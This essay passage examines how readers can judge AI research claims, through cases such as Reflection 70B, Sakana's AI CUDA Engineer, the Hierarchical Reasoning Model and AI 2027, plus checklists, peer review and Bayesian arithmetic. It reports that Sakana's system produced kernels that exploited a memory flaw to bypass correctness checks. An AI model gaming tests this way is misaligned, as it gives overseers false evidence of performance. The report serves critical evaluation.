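Muon was more expensive to test, because an optimiser is useful only if it speeds up training. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in December 2024 in a blog post, which people still cite as the source. Much of their evidence came from speed records, for which competitors train a model to a fixed standard as quickly as they can. According to PyPI's *Muon opimizer*, the download page for the code, Muon cut the record for one image-recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100, an NVIDIA chip. It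 also improved the record for matching a small version of GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. A record is a fairly demanding baseline because earlier competitors had a strong incentive to tune it well.

These models were tiny by commercial standards, so the records couldn't show whether Muon would help a large one. Moonshot reported its own larger tests in February 2025 and then trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, now includes Muon with a choice of Jordan's or Moonshot's rule for scaling the learning rate. With Moonshot's rule, developers can reuse settings they tuned for AdamW, which makes switching much easier. Muon works, though its gain in careful comparisons was smaller than early enthusiasts claimed.

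### Scores that outsiders could not reproduce

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran an AI writing start-up, announced Reflection 70B on X as the world's top open-source model. He said it was a version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training to notice and correct its own mistakes. VentureBeat repeated the claim in *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024), and on 9 September added a notice that outside testers had failed to reproduce the model's scores. Shumer apologised a day later. Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, according to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024).

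A fuller account took almost a month. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem with the model's weights, its data and the evaluation code. Chaudhary blamed a bug in that code for some of the inflated scores, as VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) describes. The revised figures were:

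| Test | Announced | After the post-mortem |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 91% | 89.02% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Most of these figures are still high, but they are Chaudhary's own, and critics noted that Glaive had had a month to train a better model. Users had also suspected that the online version was secretly passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied. The released weights couldn't settle that, because they don't show what was running on the server in September.

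The idea behind Reflection held up better than its scores. Interconnects' *Artifacts Log 4*, a digest of open models, argued that OpenAI's o1 had largely validated Reflection's technique. OpenAI released o1 a week after Reflection, and it did show that models can benefit from working through a problem at length. But o1 used large-scale reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show that Shumer's version of the idea worked.

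Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, had a similar experience in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on NVIDIA chips. The company claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's and reported a 381-fold speed-up for one operation, but the median speed-up across all 250 test tasks was 1.34-fold.

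Sakana published the kernels with its performance claim, and within days a user on X found that some of them exploited a flaw in the evaluation. The AI system had discovered a problem with how the evaluation code used memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana acknowledged this and apologised in a statement that now appears at the top of the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

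Seven months later, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed how much flawed tests can inflate results. The Sakana team ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some tasks contained steps that had no effect on the answer, so a kernel could skip them, and others produced numbers so small that a wrong answer fell within the permitted error. Kernels that exploited such loopholes could appear 50 to 120 times faster than the originals. This was a new run, so 1.49 doesn't correct the February results, but it suggests that an average without loopholes is much nearer to the original median than to the headline figure.

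Sakana's kernels stayed useful after the claim had failed. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with kernels from Sakana's archive of about 30,000, the only suitable public collection. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest supposedly correct kernel, moving to the next fastest whenever one turned out to be cheating or merely calling PyTorch.

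### How quickly corrections reach readers

The corrections to Reflection and the CUDA Engineer spread through the same channels as the claims, and almost as fast. Reflection's reputation lasted about four days. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* covered the CUDA Engineer on 24 February, late enough to report the speed-ups and the cheating in the same item (Import AI, 2025). A newsletter emailed on the day of the announcement would have reported only the speed-ups, and its writer couldn't have corrected the copies already sent.

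Web pages are easier to correct, but the corrections don't always help someone reconstruct what happened. VentureBeat kept its original article below the notice, so readers can see both. But the address of Sakana AI's announcement now leads to the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, so a reader who follows an old link from a digest finds the better research but not the claim the digest reported.

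### A good score with the wrong explanation

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model was harder to judge because its score was largely real. Researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, posted the preprint in June 2025. With only 27 million parameters, their model scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, ahead of some much larger language models. They attributed much of this to its architecture, in which one part plans slowly while another handles details quickly, and compared the design to the brain's organisation.

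They also released their code. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, used it to measure the model on puzzles that aren't public, and published the results on its blog in August, about seven weeks after the preprint. The model scored 32%, lower than the preprint had reported but still impressive for its size. ARC Prize then removed or replaced one part of the system at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of the model's score without any special tuning. A loop that repeatedly revised the model's answer contributed much more to performance than the model's architecture did, though the preprint had barely emphasised the loop.

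Rerunning the code would not have revealed this, because it would have reproduced the good score without testing the explanation for it. Digests that featured the model as a new architecture were therefore wrong about the part they emphasized most. Covering the model was still reasonable, since some later language models also run the same layers repeatedly.

### A study with no data to check

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a preprint about the effects of AI on more than a thousand scientists at a large American company. Those helped by an AI tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two prominent MIT economists praised the work, newspapers covered it, and bloggers cited it as some of the best evidence that AI was speeding up science.

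Readers couldn't examine the data, which Toner-Rodgers said came from an unnamed company. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the study with the two economists, who alerted MIT. In May MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. It cited privacy rules and gave few details, so the public still doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

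About six months passed between the preprint and MIT's statement. Any programmer could check Sakana's kernels for problems, but here outsiders could only ask whether the story was plausible. The preprint's long text, careful statistics and support from eminent readers made it look more like conventional scholarship than any of the other cases, but all of these depended on data that nobody else had seen.

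### Negative results on blogs

In October 2025, MiniMax explained why its M2 model had gone back to full attention. This explanation belongs to neither group. MiniMax had no new method to promote, and it let competitors learn how its earlier hybrid had fallen behind at larger scale, which it could easily have kept to itself.

MiniMax's account would have been hard to publish as a conference paper, because reviewers look for originality and would probably have asked for controlled experiments to show why the hybrid fell behind. Those would have been expensive for a company that had already decided what to build. A blog post let MiniMax publish the decision and its reasons while other developers were still facing the same choice. Papers can report failures too, as Zhao and colleagues did with 19 modifications, but they had set out to make a systematic comparison. ARC Prize's analysis and Chaudhary's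 post-mortem were also blog posts.

MiniMax released the weights of M2 but not of the hybrids it had rejected, so nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison or check it for mistakes. Several other companies have since used different hybrids in flagship models. MiniMax's post is good evidence that one capable team had trouble with one kind of hybrid, but much weaker evidence about linear attention in general.

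### Does a checkable artifact separate the two groups?

All four claims that held up were released with something that let others check them, such as code, weights, data or a formal proof. So were three of the four that failed or shrank, if Reflection's faulty model files count. With so few cases, that difference means almost nothing.

Where a result was announced did not predict whether it held up either. Alpöge and Shumer both used X, and OpenAI and Sakana both used their own websites, with different outcomes in each pair. The two preprints were in the weaker group, while the Reddit post and the independent blog post held up, but this does not show that Reddit is more reliable than arXiv. Reputation would have misled readers in some cases. The Reddit post was written under a pseudonym, bloc97, whereas Toner-Rodgers, who wrote one of the preprints, was at a famous university and had two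 eminent supporters.

The results that held up are easier to distinguish from those that did not by checking whether the artifact bears directly on the main claim and has survived an outsider's check. Alpöge's formula is itself the disproof, the Lean file proves the theorem that OpenAI announced, and bloc97's readers could measure the benefit on their own computers. Sakana's kernels were open to inspection but failed it. Outsiders could use Sapient's code to confirm the model's score, but not the reason for it. This test is partly circular, because surviving outside checks is most of what "held up" means. It also doesn't help on the day of an announcement, before anyone has checked the result.

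Outsiders reached a first judgement faster when a result came with an artifact they could examine, taking anywhere from a few hours to several weeks. The Toner-Rodgers study, whose data outsiders did not have, kept its reputation for months.

Even this pattern may partly reflect the choice of cases. All of them are well known, and a false claim usually becomes well known only after someone exposes it, which is easier when there is an artifact to check. False claims that nobody could check may still be circulating, and the table below would omit them, along with the many sound results that attracted no attention. The equal numbers of successes and failures reflect the selection and can't be used to estimate how often online claims turn out to be true.

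| Case | Claim | Where it appeared | What came with it | First outside check | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context for LLaMA, 2023 | Reads over 8,000 tokens without more training | Reddit | A formula that needs only a small code change | Developers of Chinese LLaMA models | Days | Held up; improved versions soon followed |
| Muon, 2024 | Trains models faster | Blog | Code and speed records | Moonshot, at larger scale | About two months | Held up, with a smaller gain than enthusiasts claimed |
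| Jacobian conjecture, 2026 | False in three dimensions | X | The explicit map | Mathematicians and proof checkers | Same day | Held up |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 2026 | False | OpenAI's website | Paper and Lean proof | Experts recruited by Williams | Before release | Held up; no practical use so far |
| Reflection 70B, 2024 | Best open model | X | Faulty model files; data and code a month later | Independent testers | Four days | Original scores failed |
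| AI CUDA Engineer, 2025 | Kernels 10 to 100 times faster | Sakana's website | Kernels and dataset | A user on X | Days | Largest gains failed; modest ones remained |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, 2025 | Brain-like architecture solves hard puzzles | arXiv | Code | ARC Prize | About seven weeks | Score shrank; architecture contributed little |
| Toner-Rodgers study, 2024 | AI greatly increases scientists' discoveries | Preprint | No data | A computer scientist, then MIT | About two months to first doubts, six to MIT's statement | Disowned by MIT |
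| MiniMax's return to full attention, 2025 | Its hybrid fell behind at scale | Blog | Weights of the final model only | No direct check | Not applicable | Useful warning; others succeeded with different hybrids |

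## How can a reader tell a finding from enthusiasm?

A newly announced result may have no independent test yet, so readers judge it by whether the idea sounds likely to work. When researchers measured how accurate such judgements are, the specialists they tested did poorly.

### How well can people predict which ideas will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that conference papers had compared, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked which method had won on most benchmarks. They gave 45 pairs to 25 researchers in language processing, five on each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each prediction. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers.

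| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 45 | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned model, all test pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts' majority vote did no better than a coin toss. The 60% figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best expert on each topic by their scores on these same pairs. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, so this agreement is weak evidence of a shared sense of what works.

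The model's lead over the experts is uncertain. It got only seven more pairs right than their majority vote did, and with 45 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about 14 percentage points. On the unpublished ideas it got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The model's result on all 1,585 pairs is much more certain, but the experts didn't attempt the full set.

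The "correct" answer was also whatever result the paper reported. If its authors had tuned their own method more carefully than the older one, a good predictor would have reproduced their mistake. The test measures how well someone can guess published results, which is not quite the same as knowing which method is better.

Later studies support the finding that models can learn this task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters chose the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. However, the dataset omitted pairs with nearly equal scores, where a reader most needs help. In *MLE-World* (2026), a specially trained model correctly predicted the output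 of 77.9% of machine-learning programs from their code, compared with 41.1% for the best general model.

Newer general models have some foresight without special training. For *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent papers, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments and gave the probability that each would pass a threshold they had set. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

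$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower forecasting score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used only the usual success rate. The improvement is real but modest, and the study had no human forecasters for comparison. The models were worse at setting priorities. The experiment they ranked highest was also the one AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, Kanke found no evidence that this was better than taking the first experiment the model had written down.

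In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the numerical scores of 1,173 experiments. The simplest guess is that the next experiment will score the same as the last. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of that guess and the lowest error that random variation allows. Models did much better when they could run experiments and react to the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, although the estimate is imprecise.

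Experts can also change their opinion of an idea once somebody tries it. In an earlier study, experts had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025), researchers carried out 43 of the ideas, and reviewers' scores for the finished projects did not differ significantly between the model's ideas and the humans'. The model's clear advantage was gone, although with so few projects the study could have missed a moderate difference.

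Readers can reasonably choose what to read next by a feeling that an idea will work, but that feeling is a poor reason to believe the idea. Asking a chatbot to judge the idea doesn't solve the problem. Kanke cites work by Ho and colleagues in which language models strongly tended to approve research proposals when asked to judge whether they were sound.

### Checking one claim, in order

The steps below start with those that need only careful reading. Many claims fail one of the first few, and the reader can then skip the rest.

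1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out to be false. "Linear attention is the future" can never be wrong on a particular date, but "this hybrid beats full attention on these nine benchmarks at equal compute" can. This step catches claims that are too vague to test. It also shows how much depends on the wording. In Kanke's study, four AI researchers or teams tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three had set the bar at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while one had set it at 8 and failed. The AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea, so the size of an effect can be more informative than whether it "worked".

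2. Trace the claim to the people who did the experiment. This catches lost conditions, and it reveals when five reports all depend on one source. It can also show that an apparent fact began as a guess. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, give the example of batch normalisation, a popular way to stabilise training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", which they never defined precisely. A later paper called the harm from this shift "well-known", although other research suggested that the explanation was wrong.

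3. Identify the comparison, then check that it was fair. A method is always better than something, on some measure. The two questions to ask are whether the researchers tuned the baseline as carefully as their own method, and whether both had the same compute. Lipton and Steinhardt describe work by Melis and colleagues, who retuned an ordinary LSTM, a design from 1997, and found that it beat a series of newer architectures. The published gains had come from better settings. If a paper changes several things at once, look for an ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time. Without it, the paper may credit the wrong part.

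4. Look at the scale, the number of training runs and the noise. This catches lucky runs and results that may hold only for small models. A gain smaller than the usual difference between repeated runs is weak evidence, however many decimal places it has. In the *TasteVal* runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain that was smaller. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. As AI systems do more of the research, readers can't assume that someone has taken this precaution.

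5. Find the artifact and ask what it proves. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's code, for example, supported its score but not the explanation for it. This step catches claims that nobody outside could check, and artifacts that support a different claim from the one in the headline.

6. Look for a test by someone who had no part in the original work. This catches mistakes that the authors would repeat every time they ran their own code. If nobody has done one, a small test may now be affordable. In Kanke's study, a single AI researcher's five experiments cost about $15 on average to design and run, and about a quarter of all the experiments checked a claim in the original paper. They used one graphics chip for at most 45 minutes and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so this approach can test a claim about small models but not one about the frontier.

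7. Ask who benefits if people believe the claim. Employers, investors and researchers with a reputation to protect all have interests. An interest doesn't make a result false, but it suggests where to look again, especially at choices the authors were free to make, such as which benchmarks to report. This step comes last because it can't settle anything by itself. A company's fair and repeatable experiment is better evidence than a disinterested person's impression.

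### How published checklists compare

Several research groups have published tools for similar purposes. Two concern "grey literature", meaning material such as blog posts, white papers and videos published outside formal academic channels. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi and colleagues, 2017) gives a scored checklist for it, and *Practitioner-generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research* (Rainer and Williams, 2020) concentrates on blogs. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, such as medicine or sociology.

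| Tool | Form | Most useful for | Missing from its list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garousi and colleagues | 20 scored questions | Aims, references, vested interests | Tuning, compute, noise |
| Rainer and Williams | 61 unscored questions | The author's experience, how they reached their conclusions | Tuning, compute, noise |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 32 items in 8 groups | Baselines, tuning, uncertainty, code | Equal compute, authors' interests |
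| Lipton and Steinhardt | Four common faults | Vague words, wrongly credited gains | Noise, artifacts |

None of them fits an architecture claim on a blog. The two lists for grey literature help readers judge the writer but not the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues cover the experiment much better, but they explicitly exclude research on machine-learning methods, such as a typical NeurIPS paper, though they note that parts of their list could still be useful there. Lipton and Steinhardt address methods papers. The other two faults they describe are presenting speculation as explanation and using mathematics to impress. Using mathematics this way is a danger for readers, since Wen, Si and colleagues found that mathematical complexity often misled their experts into backing the weaker idea. But Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples to start a discussion, so the examples don't show how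 common the faults are.

Adding up points on a checklist is a bad way to judge a single claim. When Garousi and colleagues tried their checklist on five sources, a blog post scored 13 out of 20 and a bachelor's thesis 12. All five passed their example threshold of 10. A source earns one point for conclusions that the data support, the same as for having a date. Another point depends on citations, shares and comments, which measure attention. A source could therefore rest on an unfair comparison and still score highly.

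Rainer and Williams left scores out of their checklist because they thought it too early to set a standard. In their survey of 44 software researchers, they found no consensus on whether blog posts are credible or how to judge them. Some respondents gave opinions on blogs after saying they seldom or never read them, and only one comment referred to any research. Rainer and Williams point out that researchers criticise bloggers for these same habits. They also call their checklist preliminary and say it still needs validation.

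The evidence that checklists help mostly concerns what authors report. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. A year later, after the conference introduced a checklist, more than 75% did. The increase can't all be attributed to the checklist, because the conference's 2019 programme also had a code-submission policy and a challenge to reproduce papers. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from language-processing conferences and found that authors reported more about settings and efficiency after the checklist arrived. Submissions that promised open code got reproducibility scores 8% higher, but those scores were reviewers' ratings, not results of reproduction attempts.

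Less evidence exists on whether checklists improve judgement. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS programme, records that a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful and that these reviewers gave papers higher scores. The report presents this as a sign that the checklist works. But reviewers who already liked a paper may have been more pleased with its answers, and a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. The report also doesn't settle how the checklist affected the quality of the final papers. Even if checklists' effect on readers' accuracy is uncertain, they are worth having because authors who must answer a question about tuning give readers something to check.

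### A dismissive claim, worked through

In 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, debated Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. One commenter said that open models still look much like GPT-2 and that the gains since then came mostly from scale and training. Another replied that Qwen3.5 keeps full attention in only one layer in four. The detail about Qwen3.5 is a fact, the resemblance to GPT-2 is a judgement, and the explanation of the gains is a claim about causes.

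The reply is right about the layout of Qwen3.5, which anyone can look up in the model's configuration file. That layout disproves the idea that nothing in open models has changed, but it describes only one family of models, and most of the gallery's 2026 flagships don't use such a hybrid.

Whether such changes are fundamental depends on what "fundamental" means. It is what Lipton and Steinhardt, borrowing from the early AI researcher Marvin Minsky, call a "suitcase word", one that packs several meanings together. If it means giving up the transformer's stack of attention and feed-forward layers, almost no leading model has changed fundamentally since GPT-2. But GPT-2 used all its parameters for every token and none of those flagships does, so they have all changed fundamentally if that is the difference that counts. Two people could agree about every layer of every model and still argue about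 the word, so it is more useful to ask which change they mean.

Testing the claim that scale and training caused most of the gains requires experiments that vary the architecture, data and compute separately. A diagram can show that a layer changed, but not how much the change helped. A design that looks familiar may still have contributed a lot, since a small alteration can make a large model much easier to train. Patel and Han found that newer text helped more than newer recipes, which gives the first commenter some support, though only for small models. At the frontier, scale and architecture are hard to separate. Mixtures of experts made much larger models affordable, so some of the credit for scale belongs to the design.

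The first commenter may therefore be largely right about the causes, but the gallery can't show it. The reply doesn't refute that claim either, because most of Qwen3.5's ability could come from its training even if its attention design is very different.

Readers often don't check dismissive claims this way because the claims sound cautious. "It's just scale" and "it's the new architecture" are both causal claims, and both need a source, a comparison and a fair test. Sceptics can also have interests, such as keeping a reputation for seeing through hype.

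Noise can mislead sceptics as easily as enthusiasts. A result that is statistically indistinguishable from the baseline doesn't prove that a method has no effect. In the Tencent study, for example, a change that truly added 0.3 percentage points would usually have produced an inconclusive result. It would be fair to summarise such a result as "Zhao and colleagues found no clear gain at this size", but the evidence wouldn't support saying "it doesn't work".

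A reader can often be right without having good judgement. If only about 15% of published modifications give another team a clear gain, someone who dismisses all of them without reading the papers will be right about 85% of the time, but will also dismiss useful ones such as RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

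## How much weight should a blog post or a reviewed paper get?

When a result is announced, a reader may know little about it except where it appeared. People who follow AI disagree about how much that should count. Some trust reviewed work more, and worry that influential claims reach the public as blog posts no referee has seen. Others consider review status weak evidence in AI, or think a post with open data and comments is easier to check than a paper.

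### A forecast that no journal reviewed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI could match people at most intellectual work by 2027. It came with five research appendices and simulation code, and it appeared on the group's own website. One of its two methods for estimating dates extended a trend that METR had measured. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's time horizon $h$ as the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If a task takes people time $t$, the model's chance of success follows a curve of the form

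$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They found that $h$ had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

A physicist who blogs as titotal took the forecast apart two months later. In titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), much of the criticism concerns a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% probability. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes time $T$, then all the doublings there could ever be take

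$$T + 0.9T + 0.9^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1 - 0.9} = 10T$$

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite in 50 months, whether it starts at an hour or at a few nanoseconds. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the equation and very little on the data. titotal also found another simple curve that matched the past equally well but gave drastically different predictions.

In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen saw the critique as vindicating his long-held view that warnings about AI catastrophe need traditional peer review and formal modelling. The order of events supports him. Under peer review, referees would have read the model before the public did, and the forecasters would have had to answer them. Instead, many people read the uncorrected version and never saw the critique, and the long appendices looked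 thorough to readers who couldn't assess them.

The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, replied that titotal's critique was itself the peer review. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had checked it for factual errors, agreed with some of its points and promised several changes. titotal had published the code behind the graphs, so others could check the critique too. This took about two months, less than ICML takes to review a paper. Zvi also defended part of the model, arguing that its accelerating curve was only meant to run forward from the present, when AI can already do tasks long enough to speed up research.

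But titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027, and criticized it only because it kept spreading, including in a video with millions of views. Work that nobody has heard of doesn't attract critics this way. *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse* (dynomight, 2025) argues for open criticism, in which someone posts an idea quickly, strangers find mistakes, and the author accepts some corrections and disputes others. A reader replied that machine learning already works much like this, and that the public criticism goes almost entirely to famous work. Conference review makes an expert read even a paper that barely gets into a theory conference, which nobody would write a forum post about.

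That reply seems to me the best argument for review, but it also limits what review is good for. Open criticism of a famous claim can be more thorough than a conference report, while review covers the thousands of papers that will never be famous. Times Higher Education's *Yes, peer review sucks. But attention-economy hellscapes would be worse* argues that good work would be very hard to find if researchers just uploaded everything to open repositories. The article suggests public comments and ratings as one remedy, though readers can rate a paper long before anyone has checked it.

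NeurIPS accepted the paper behind the METR graph for its main track in 2025, which is a counterexample to the complaint that influential claims escape review. Acceptance doesn't resolve the objections in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which include contrived tasks and a very small, biased sample of people, or the question of how to read the graph's scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

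Review and later criticism can also work on the same paper. Before *Nature* published DeepSeek's account of its R1 model, reviewers' comments led the team to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. A researcher still found enough to object to in the paper's methods and scientific claims to write a critical commentary, and explains why in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*

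### Are blogs easier to check?

Lakens (2017), in *Five reasons blog posts are of higher scientific quality than journal articles*, argues that blogs are more open than journal articles. He says that bloggers link to their data and code, readers can see objections in the comments, anyone can take part whatever their reputation, mistakes are easy to fix, and access is free. When a table of sample sizes in his own 2014 article contained an error, the journal published a correction, but he couldn't find the correction after searching for 15 minutes, whereas he could have fixed a blog post at once.

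Each of these advantages depends on the blogger. Lakens had in mind posts by scientists for other scientists, mostly in psychology, where many journals did not require authors to share data. An AI company's launch post may leave out the experiments behind a central claim, as Alibaba's did for the attention layers of Qwen3-Next, while many conference papers come with code. Because posts are easy to correct, a writer can also change a claim without leaving a trace, and Lakens grants that science needs a stable record. When a climate-sceptic blog used his post to argue that blogs are better than journals, Lakens replied in the comments that he had written an opinion piece and had no data. Openness is a good reason to trust a particular post more, but not every blog post is open.

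Irpan thinks blog posts encourage people to state opinions, while papers encourage them to state truths. Irpan's own example was a post on the failings of deep reinforcement learning, which could have been a survey paper. As a blog post, it could be blunt, skip the definitions that every paper repeats, and include videos of the failures in the main text. Readers who know they are getting an informed opinion can treat it as one. AI 2027 was harder to classify because it was a set of judgements about the future with the appendices and code of a research paper. Many readers probably trusted it as they would a paper.

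Some researchers skip formal publication because preparing a conference paper can use up much of their research time, and a plainly written post or a preprint may reach the same specialists sooner. Publication makes more sense when the intended readers are outside the writer's circle and won't take unreviewed work seriously, or when a young researcher needs a record that employers recognise. The usual counterargument is that researchers underrate the benefits of publication because most of those benefits go to other people. Writing for strangers also exposes gaps in an argument, and referees may know of earlier work that the writer has missed. Still, work often goes unreviewed only because the researchers chose to spend their time on something else.

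### Bayes' rule, with an illustration

Bayes' rule turns this argument into a calculation. Let $H$ be a claim and $E$ a new piece of evidence. In odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Odds of $a$ to $b$ correspond to a probability of $a/(a+b)$.

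Suppose, for example, that a preprint announces a change to the transformer, and $H$ is the claim that another team would get a clear gain from it. A base rate of 10% is within the range found for such changes and gives $H$ odds of 1 to 9. A conference then accepts the paper. If acceptance is twice as likely when $H$ is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%. The ratio of 2 is a guess, because the 2.9 from the NeurIPS experiment measured only how well two committees agreed.

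Next, an independent team tests the change and finds a gain. If such a test would find a gain 80% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, this result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 8. The odds rise to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%.

Ten blog posts then repeat the paper's result. They would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability that the result is true stays at 64%. A reader who had skipped the replication and counted each post as evidence with a ratio of 2 would have gone from 18% to 99.6%.

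Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the example | After acceptance | After replication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 64% |
| Base rate of 5% | 10% | 46% |
| Base rate of 30% | 46% | 87% |
| Acceptance ratio of 1 | 10% | 47% |
| Acceptance ratio of 3 | 25% | 73% |
| Replication ratio of 3 | 18% | 40% |
| Replication ratio of 20 | 18% | 82% |
| Replication fails | 18% | 5% |

Doubling any one input doubles the final odds, so the inputs that matter most are the ones a reader is least sure of, here the base rate and the quality of the replication. Varying either within plausible limits can move the answer by about 40 percentage points, compared with 26 for the value of acceptance. Finding out how the second team ran its test is therefore usually more useful than arguing about a conference's prestige.

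The replication ratio depends mainly on how often a useless change would appear to work. If that happened a quarter of the time instead of a tenth, the ratio would fall from 8 to about 3. Making the test certain to detect a real gain would raise the ratio only from 8 to 10. Repeated runs and a well-tuned baseline help because they reduce false successes.

The same arithmetic explains why a missing review means different things in different fields. Suppose that in one field, 95% of sound papers and 60% of unsound ones pass review. Acceptance then has a ratio of about 1.6, but its absence has a ratio of 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, which is a serious warning. In AI, where good researchers often don't submit their work for review, the shares might be 50% and 25%. Acceptance then has the ratio of 2 used above, and its absence has a ratio of 0.50/0.75, or two thirds. These figures are also invented,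 but they show how both camps can be partly right, since acceptance in AI can be some evidence that a paper is sound even though its absence means little.

### When sources depend on each other

Multiplying ratios works only if each is calculated in the light of the evidence already counted. For two pieces of evidence, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H, E_1)}$$

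The ten posts fail at the second fraction, because once the paper exists, they are about as likely either way.

Partial dependence is harder to notice. Suppose the second team runs the original code, including its badly tuned baseline. A false claim would then survive perhaps 60% of the time instead of 10%, and the ratio would fall from 8 to 1.3. The probability would rise only from 18% to 23%, even though a digest could accurately report that an outside team had reproduced the gain.

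Forecasts can also depend on each other. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They had changed their minds largely because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. They published quickly and admitted they might have made modelling errors. METR's report, this forecast and a few news stories about both would agree mostly because they rely on the same estimate, which outsiders cannot fully check. Someone who read them all might think that several experts had reached the same conclusion separately.

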